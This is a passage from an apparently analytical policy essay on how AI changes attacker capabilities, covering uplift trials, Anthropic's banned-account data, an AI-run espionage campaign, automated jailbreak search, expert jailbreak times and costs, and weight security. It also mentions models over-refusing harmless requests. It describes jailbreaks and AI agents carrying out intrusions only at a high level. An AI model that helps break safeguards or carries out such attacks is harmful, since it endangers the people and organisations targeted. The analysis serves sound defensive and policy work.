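The other alternatives also depend on assumptions about attackers. When Anthropic says its filters are below the standard that more capable models require, it must have some idea of whom the filters should stop. Vetted access assumes that attackers can't pass the checks or take over an approved account, which is more plausible for a lone criminal than for an intelligence service. Controls on chemical ingredients assume that attackers have to buy the ingredients on the open market. Rescorla's own conclusion is about "sophisticated and well-funded actors", but he doesn't specify how sophisticated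 or well funded.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how errors by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Starting from mistakes instead of attackers helps find weak points, since a careless decision can be dangerous whoever takes advantage of it. But the paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Such predictions are hard to make without some picture of who carries out the attack and how they get their AI.

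Supporters of these alternatives can reply that a rough picture of the attacker is good enough for deciding when to act. Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in hospital software, and the software's makers can fix 50 a month, so fixing them all would take a year. The developer expects criminals to have a comparable model in six to nine months, but doesn't know whether the first to use it will be an amateur or an organised gang. In either case, the developer should give the makers access now and have everyone else wait, and the makers should start with the flaws that endanger patients. The developer does need to know whether criminals already have such a model, because if they do, withholding its own would achieve little.

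Certifying a safeguard requires a precise definition of the attacker. If a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of getting through at least once, while a team whose software tries 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed. A regulator who doesn't know which attacker to expect can't say whether the filter is good enough.

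Forecasts of AI progress show the same difference. Meserole cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score about 87 per cent on a well-known software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 per cent then, and Anthropic later reported 93 per cent for Mythos. An error of that size could matter a great deal to someone promising that a filter will hold, though it hardly matters to someone scheduling early access for defenders.

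This reply works better for starting a delay than for ending one. A company can hold back a model because of a general worry about criminals, but it eventually has to decide that the worry no longer justifies waiting. It could set a fixed period, as Anthropic is doing experimentally by waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train their successors, or it could wait until defenders have repaired a certain share of the flaws. Neither rule requires a detailed description of the attacker. But Anthropic has tied the general release of its new frontier models to better filters, so before that release it will have to decide which attackers the filters need to stop.

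## Does AI turn weak attackers into strong ones?

AI could bring many more amateurs into hacking, or it could let one amateur do what used to take a professional. A fixed scale of attackers still works fairly well if there are only more amateurs. They still belong to OC1, the lowest of RAND's five classes of attack operation, so defences designed for OC1 stop each of them about as often as before, and a developer only has to allow for more attempts. But if amateurs start to work like professionals, few attackers will be as weak as the ones those defences were designed to stop.

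Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI has begun to move amateur attackers up the scale, at least against badly defended targets. There is much less evidence about the higher classes of attacker, which matter most for the theft of frontier models.

### How much labour separates the classes

RAND's headcounts and durations show how many times AI would have to multiply one class's labour to equal that of the next. Some of the durations are vague, so the figures below assume that "several" means five, that the "years" of an OC5 operation are five years, and that a week has five working days and a month has 20.

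An amateur who works for five days supplies five person-days. A lone professional who works for five weeks supplies 25, or five times as much. Ten professionals working for five months supply 1,000, or 40 times as much as the lone professional.

| Step up the scale | Labour before | Labour after | Multiplier needed | Most that people could still do themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | 5 person-days | 25 person-days | 5 | 20% of the work |
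| OC2 to OC3 | 25 person-days | 1,000 person-days | 40 | 2.5% |
| OC3 to OC4 | 1,000 person-days | 24,000 person-days | 24 | About 4% |
| OC4 to OC5 | 24,000 person-days | 1,200,000 person-days | 50 | 2% |

The last column comes from a limit on how much AI can speed up a job. If AI does 90 per cent of the job instantly, people still have to do the other tenth, so it gets done at most ten times faster. In general, if people do a share h of the work, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/h. A lone professional would have to hand at least 97.5 per cent of the work to AI to match a ten-person gang.

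The vague durations affect only the multipliers for the two highest steps. If "several" and "years" mean three instead of five, the multiplier from OC3 to OC4 rises to 40 and the multiplier from OC4 to OC5 falls to 30.

Attackers need more than labour. At the bottom of the scale, the most important other need is skill, since a hundred amateurs may never spot a flaw that one expert would notice in an afternoon. AI may supply that skill as well as the labour, which would make the step from OC1 to OC2 easier than it looks. Further up, attackers also need things a model cannot provide, such as a state's legal protection, a recruited insider, or access to networks that an intelligence service has built up over decades. Some steps also take time regardless of the number of workers, because the attacker has to wait for an employee to make a mistake. The multipliers are therefore a reasonable guide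 for the lower classes but probably too low for the upper ones.

### What Anthropic found in banned accounts

The largest public dataset on how attackers use AI comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to show what the user had been doing. They matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

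Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm they wanted, and the damage they did or could have done. Guru and colleagues added these parts instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

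The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Users also moved from breaking into networks towards working inside them. Searches for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Such late-stage work was still unusual. Only 54 users got Claude's help to move between machines within a network, compared with 560 who used it to write malware. But those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all users.

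Technical skill made little difference to how many techniques users employed. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in that remaining score. Anthropic attributes this to AI now doing the technical work that less sophisticated users could not do themselves.

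Anthropic was scoring its own data with its own formula, though, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. There was about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in the first half-year, and about 1.3 for every one in the second. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, but it is possible, especially as people who do more inside a network may also leave the detailed evidence that got an account into the study.

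The comparison of 16 techniques with 20 is weaker evidence than it appears. Guru and colleagues found that several low-risk users used more than 30, so a long list of techniques doesn't make someone dangerous. An amateur can ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them. The low correlation could also partly reflect errors in judging users' skill, which is hard to infer from account activity. Most importantly, nobody knows what these people would have achieved without Claude.

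One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as state-sponsored, got the maximum score of 100. In an espionage campaign that the company disrupted and reported in November 2025, the group built software that let Claude run much of the operation. Claude carried out commands, exploited flaws, stole credentials and decided what to do next, while people stepped in at a few key moments. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did, and Guru and colleagues attribute its success to how it chained them together.

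GTG-1002 was state-backed from the start, so its campaign is better evidence that a capable group can replace much of its own labour with AI than that AI makes weak attackers strong. The campaign still matters for weaker attackers because the hard part was writing the software around the model, and others can copy such software once it exists.

### Trials with hackers

An experiment can compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. Anthropic could not make that comparison with its banned accounts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run such an experiment. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI.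 The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest of these came out in August 2025, 16 months ago.

The participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained participants by 5. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who solved a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were generally not statistically significant. Even at face value, a 2.2-fold speed-up is less than half the fivefold increase that separates OC1 from OC2.

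AI helped novices most with the first tasks in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the models gave beginners some basic skills and the motivation to continue. A fixed scale can accommodate this, because onboarding brings new people into OC1 without turning them into professionals. The models' safeguards also held people back. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those refused needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Criminals using a model that doesn't refuse requests might have done somewhat better.

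Four weeks after RAND published these results, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported different results on the same challenges, this time using an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to intervene when a process got stuck.

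The human participants had eight hours and mostly failed at the harder challenges, so the agent did the work at least eight times faster than they would have. That is more than the multiplier of five between OC1 and OC2 but less than the multiplier of 40 between OC2 and OC3. The true figure may be much higher, because nobody knows how long the participants would have needed. An OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay to run the agent on the entire set of challenges at least 50 times, so an amateur could afford to attack many similar targets and keep only the successes.

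This second result is also limited because the target systems were passive, with nobody watching for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues note that such tests leave out how AI helps defenders. They also did not test the agent with a new group of novices. They think some non-technical people would still struggle to install it, though chatbots can help them.

The two RAND results are consistent because an agent requires less skill from its user than a chatbot does. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice, notice its mistakes and carry out each step, whereas an agent does most of this itself. A trial of 2025 chatbots is therefore not a reason to worry less about 2026 agents.

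Some evidence suggests that AI helps experts more than beginners. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day hacking contest in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Those teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the others overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams got weaker results. If that pattern held for real attacks, AI would widen the gaps between RAND's classes. But the teams were not assigned AI at random, so those with agents may have differed from the others to begin with. The figures also come from Hack The Box, the company that ran the contest. The experts' advantage may also be temporary, because it depends on people having to steer the agent, and in RAND's second test the agent needed little steering.

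### A trial in a biology laboratory

An agent can do every step of a purely digital attack, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out for themselves how to do each one and which materials to use.

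A random half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so most of the work used models that are now at least 17 months old.

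AI did not help novices complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

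So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. These experts overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be careful with reference adversaries based only on expert opinion.

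Some of the reasons for the small effect may not last. Participants struggled to get accurate answers, and the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Newer models probably make fewer such errors. Other obstacles are harder to remove. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling delicate samples is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Hong and colleagues also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

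The trial gives regulators a reason to describe biological and digital attackers separately. A novice with a 2026 agent might well belong in a higher attacker class for hacking, but there is no comparable evidence that the agent would make the same novice more dangerous in a laboratory.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Reports of real attacks can show whether results from labs and competitions carry over to criminals. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with access from illegal resellers. Compared with human hackers, the AI worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from its failures and cost little to run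 at scale.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools the agents used gave attackers no new capability. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, so most of these attacks would probably have failed against a company that properly met RAND's SL1 or SL2. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future software might be stealthier.

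The FBI puts more weight on unskilled attackers. Its alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes Artex, a free program that turns a goal in plain language into an attack by AI agents. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and criminals were using it by August. The FBI says Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

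These descriptions show what Artex makes possible but don't identify who was using it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states have used it. A state-backed team that works faster with Artex has not moved up from a lower class of attacker. The extent of some of the damage is also uncertain. The FBI's alert says that a break-in at a backup service enabled access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers, but the version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

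On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning beyond Artex. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says that attackers with AI have targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. (The Trump administration requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI did not identify the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so it is impossible to tell how capable they were before they had AI.

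In the December warning, the FBI says that AI-enabled attacks quickly link several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. This helps to reconcile the two agencies' views. Each mistake may be old and familiar, as the NCSC says, but combining them used to take an experienced person. An amateur whose AI can combine them gains that professional skill without using any new weakness.

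The agencies' view is changing quickly. On 3 November, the NCSC warned that incidents might surge, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)). Three weeks later, the agency reported the "marked rise". On 1 December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

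The warnings and RAND's second test together make it likely that some attackers have moved from OC1 to OC2 when they attack ordinary organisations. They do not show that small groups can now match OC3 or OC4 attackers against a well-defended AI company.

### When expert attackers are no longer scarce

A rise in the number of attacks can cause serious harm even if no attacker moves up a class. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, argues that most organisations have been relying on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert hackers because they are few and have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good.

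AI can end this scarcity without running whole attacks, by speeding up the steps that used to wait for an expert. Suppose 1,000 expert teams can each attack five organisations a year, and 100,000 organisations are worth attacking. At most 5 per cent will face an expert attack each year. If AI lets each team work ten times faster, that maximum rises to 50 per cent. The teams are no more skilled and RAND's definitions still describe them correctly, but many organisations that could once reasonably ignore them no longer can.

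Irregular also argues that attackers gain more than defenders, because an attacker can choose the weakest point while a defender has to protect everything. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it accepts that defenders can use the same models to find risky changes and test their systems continuously. Current AI attacks are also noisy, which gives defenders an advantage they did not have against human experts.

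The scarcity of expert attackers has protected frontier AI companies less than most, since their models are valuable enough to attract experts anyway. It may have protected their suppliers a great deal. A small contractor with access to a developer's network, previously not worth an expert's time, could become the easiest way in. A regulator that keeps a fixed scale would therefore still have to reconsider which companies need to meet each level.

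### A study that would settle the question

Existing studies have either compared people with and without AI or tested an agent on its own. Neither kind of study shows whether an amateur with a current agent can match a professional without one. A better trial would recruit amateurs and lone professionals and randomly give half of each group the strongest AI that criminals can obtain. The other half would get only the tools of 2024, the year RAND defined its attacker classes. Everyone would attack copies of an AI company's network that contain dummy files instead of model weights. The copies would be built to different RAND security levels, and working defenders would watch them. Amateurs would get five days and $1,000, and professionals five weeks and $10,000, in line with RAND's OC1 and OC2 classes.

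Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise in completion from 19 to 40 per cent. At that size, the four groups would need 4,500 person-days, or about 19 years of one person's work, and at most $1.65 million in attack budgets. Too few people finished in Hong's study, so the researchers should also record how far each participant gets and whether the defenders notice. The groups without AI would take part only once, because their tools never change. The researchers could repeat the AI half of the trial whenever a much better model becomes available to criminals.

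Testing the higher classes would cost far more. Each group of 75 OC3 teams would need about 310 years of work and up to $75 million, so researchers would have to accept fewer teams and less certain answers. For OC4 and OC5, they could probably test only individual steps of an attack.

A trial would show what attackers could do, but not how many of them do it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that risk assessments should also study how attackers adopt AI and how much harm results. Investigators could take a random sample of real break-ins each quarter and record, where they can, what the attackers had done before, which AI they used and when they needed human skill.

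If amateurs (OC1) with AI got as far as professionals (OC2) without it, and similar amateurs then began to appear in real break-ins, a regulator should stop treating OC1 and OC2 as separate threats. If AI helped both groups about equally, professionals would still be more capable, and the regulator could keep the scale but require a higher level of protection. If amateurs started more attacks but didn't complete more of them, the existing classes could stay as they are.

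## Do misuse safeguards keep pace with automated jailbreak search?

Refusals slowed some participants in RAND's hacking trial, but the participants were typing their requests by hand. An attacker can instead have one AI model search for jailbreaks in another, continuously and cheaply.

A few developers have made their safeguards much harder to break, at least for the most dangerous requests. Expert testers still get through, often within hours, and a cheap automated search is enough to break the safeguards on some frontier models.

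### Setting models against each other

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to jailbreak other AI models. The attackers were 22 open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. The 29 targets included closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In each of more than 600 pairs, the attacker had up to 25 attempts to get an answer to each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate model judged the replies. They repeated this with up to four automated methods and kept the highest success rate for each pair.

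An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. More capable targets were also harder to break. The strongest attacker answered about 62 per cent of the test questions correctly. Success against targets declined gradually as they approached that score and fell sharply once they passed it.

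The researchers fitted a curve to these results using log-odds. If something has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, and the fitted relation is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79.

For a target that scores 0.80, the formula gives these predictions:

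| Attacker's score | Attacker's log-odds | Capability gap | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.90 | −2.34 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 65% |

"Success" here is the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets answered within its 25 attempts. A prediction of 9 per cent therefore means that a typical attacker gets answers to four or five of the 50 requests, not that 91 per cent of attackers get no answers.

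The formula depends only on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's. Predicted success is 31 per cent whether both score 0.80 or both score 0.90, so it stays constant if both sides improve together. But a model already on sale usually keeps the score it had at release. If attackers move from a model scoring 0.62 to one scoring 0.90, their predicted success against the same target rises from 9 to 65 per cent.

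### When a licence test expires

Suppose a regulator licenses a model only if attackers can get answers to no more than 20 per cent of dangerous requests. The formula then gives a maximum capability gap of about −0.34, so a target that scores 0.80 passes if the best attacking model scores below about 0.74. The regulator could write the 0.74 limit on the licence in place of an expiry date, and the developer would have to retest the model when attackers could obtain one that scores above the limit.

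Panfilov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. Current policies lack this kind of review trigger. Developers could need to retest often, since the AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks.

The formula also implies that human testers will succeed less often as models become more capable. The researchers treated a human tester as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. Such a tester would succeed on 31 per cent of requests against an equally capable model, but on only about 11 per cent against a model scoring 0.95 and 2 per cent against one scoring 0.98. A regulator that hired the same people every year, without giving them better AI, would see fewer attacks succeed each time. The test would not detect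 whether criminals' automated searches were getting stronger over the same years.

### How far to trust the curve

The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, because no attacker in the study scored much above 0.62. Some attackers matched or exceeded their targets, but those targets were weak models. The study doesn't show whether a very capable attacker has the same advantage over a very capable target.

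A knowledge test is also an indirect measure of skill at jailbreaking. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on social-science questions than with their scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because persuasion helps. If so, a regulator that chose the test team's model by its hacking ability could pick the wrong one. A weaker model trained specifically for jailbreaking might also do much better than its score suggests, although such models have so far often worked poorly against newer targets. Better attack methods shifted the whole curve in the attacker's favour, so a target can become easier to break even if no new model is released.

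The measure becomes less reliable near the top of the scale. The difference between 0.97 and 0.98 counts as much in the formula as that between 0.62 and 0.71. A few badly written questions could therefore change the prediction considerably for the best models.

Four early Llama models from Meta, three of them versions of Llama 2, resisted attacks far better than the curve predicts, and the researchers left them out of the fit. They think Llama 2 resisted partly because it refused too readily, sometimes turning down harmless requests, and that the Llama 3 model had been trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the curve. The exceptions are encouraging because they show that a developer can make a model safer than its general ability would suggest, but customers may not accept a model that refuses so much.

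The newest models in the study came out in the first half of 2025. Its open-weight targets relied only on their training and a standard safety instruction for protection. Frontier developers now protect their models with several layers of filters, which may respond quite differently to a more capable attacker.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives figures for systems with such layers. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks and record how long it takes to find one. Davies, who heads the team that plays the attacker, gives further figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, cover more recent models.

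| Target | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024 or 2025 | Biological | 10 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
| Recent models from two developers | Biological | About 30 minutes for one, 5 hours for the other | Davies |
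| A single model | Biological, then other harms | About 5 hours, then 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often a matter of hours, in every round of testing | OpenAI |

The first two rows show a rise of about 40 times in half a year. They are not comparable with the last two rows, which therefore do not show that progress then stopped, because biological requests are easier to guard against. Few people have a harmless reason to ask for help with a dangerous virus, but security staff routinely ask about software flaws. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 monitoring on deliberately difficult examples and found that it caught 94.8 per cent of the biological ones and 80.6 per cent of those about hacking, so it missed almost four times as large a share of the hacking examples.

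The testers had advantages over real attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the institute read the exact wording of its policies and its safety monitor's reasoning, and see immediately how the filters classified each attempt. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But criminals aren't limited to a few days of testing before a product launch. Even an OC1 amateur has several days, so six or seven hours of work is a barrier only to people who lack the skill, and AI may increasingly provide that skill.

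By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found at least one jailbreak for every system it had tested. According to the institute, the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

### Whether smarter models defend themselves

The AI Security Institute and Panfilov's team disagree about what makes a model hard to jailbreak. In the team's capability-gap study, a curve based on the target's ability explained 83 per cent of the variation in attack success, once the four Llama models were excluded. The institute found that ability explained only about 10 per cent (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work developers put into them, and warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its filters don't improve too.

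Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models and attackers. Panfilov and colleagues compared models ranging from very small ones to OpenAI's o3, a range wide enough for ability to matter a lot. The institute used attacks that people devised in a public competition and measured ability with a different test. Davies acknowledges a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but it is tiny compared with the 40-fold improvement from targeted work.

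In the formula, nothing changes if attacker and target improve together, because it assumes that a target's own ability protects it. If the institute is right, an improving attacker will have more success against new models as well as old ones, unless developers keep adding safeguards.

Results from OpenAI's recent models mostly support the institute. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without its filters, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, although it was more capable. Its filters and other cyber safeguards, however, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but also got in the way of some legitimate users. In October, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whose safety training OpenAI had updated, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol whatever the simulated attacker's budget, according to Bao in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report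 on OpenAI's tests. Capability kept rising in November, but OpenAI found that its next models were less resistant, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What an automated search costs

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models. It estimated what an attacker using its automated software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost an estimated $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more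 than $14,000.

RAND assumes that an amateur (OC1) has up to $1,000, enough to break either of the two weaker models several times. Breaking the two stronger models would cost more than the $10,000 budget of a lone professional (OC2), but only a small part of the $1 million available to a criminal syndicate (OC3).

Money is a poor substitute for skill in these estimates, though. The AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours, but FAR.AI's software failed to find a universal jailbreak for the same model family. FAR.AI cautions that its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. If a reference adversary specified a budget but not a level of skill, a developer would therefore not know what its safeguards had to withstand.

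OpenAI ran a much larger search, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, the whole budget of an OC3 operation. The best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running, compared with 83 per cent when they weren't blocking anything. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the success rate with this jailbreak fell to zero. But that result covers only one known attack, and the AI Security Institute expects further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up more jailbreaks like those it has already reported.

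Skilled attackers can also combine both approaches. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team used software to send thousands of requests to a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The model eventually gave them a full recipe. The article does not name the model.

Breaking the best safeguards costs far more than breaking the worst, which limits what a licence for a single model can achieve. Someone who cannot break Claude may switch to Grok, and will lose only the difference in how useful the two models are for the attack. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found already has a remedy in use at another company. If so, a regulator could considerably raise the cost of breaking the weakest safeguards without waiting for new research.

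### Finding and repairing

Developers can also keep up by repairing safeguards faster than attackers break them. A company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). But researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them, and criminals have no reason to report the ones they find.

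A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose an attacker needs f days to find a jailbreak, the developer needs r days to notice and fix it, and the attacker then starts again. The AI model is open to misuse for a share r/(f + r) of the time. If the search takes seven days and the repair takes one, that share is an eighth. If AI cuts the search to one day and the repair still takes one, the share rises to half. To bring it back to an eighth, the developer must also cut its repair time by a factor of seven, to about three and a half hours.

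In practice, r depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices misuse, and companies publish little about that. Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a repair works. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made several updates after the AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

### Testing old safeguards against new attackers

Published figures mostly compare new safeguards with the attackers of the same month. They can't show whether a change in the result came from better defences, better attackers or a different team of testers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test old and new safeguards against attackers with old and new AI. The average times to a universal jailbreak might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

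| | January's safeguards | July's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with January's AI | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Attackers with July's AI | 3 hours | 12 hours |

Here, breaking the latest product with the latest AI took 10 hours in January and takes 12 in July, so the developer has kept pace. But July's AI can break the January product in only three hours. If the licence required eight, the developer should have to retest or replace any copies of the January version still in use.

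The testers should include both beginners and experts, and they should attack the complete product, including its filters and account bans, without inside information. The time needed to break the safeguards varies a great deal, so each of the four combinations would need many attempts. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, researchers would need about 33 successful breaks per combination to reliably detect a halving of the average time. With the times in the table, that comes to roughly 2,100 hours, or about a year of one expert's work.

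Spreading that year of work over many people would be harder than paying for it, because anyone who has broken one version has an advantage against the next. Researchers can restart automated attackers with no memory of earlier attempts, so these attackers could do most of the runs while a smaller group of people checked that the results also held for human experts. The work would not fit into the usual period before a release, when some outside testers now get days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). It could continue after the release only if developers kept their old filters working, and a regulator would probably have to require that.

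## Can model weights be protected once exploit development is automated?

A developer can repair a broken filter within hours, but it can't get back model weights that somebody has copied. Software flaws are one of the main ways to reach stored weights, because the servers that hold them run operating systems and management tools that nobody has fully checked. Once AI can find and use such flaws by itself, any improvement in its ability to write exploits also makes weights easier to steal.

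The evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary software defences won't reliably keep out an attacker with frontier AI. Limits built into hardware probably could, but they take years to develop, while AI's hacking ability has been doubling every few months.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was 16 minutes.

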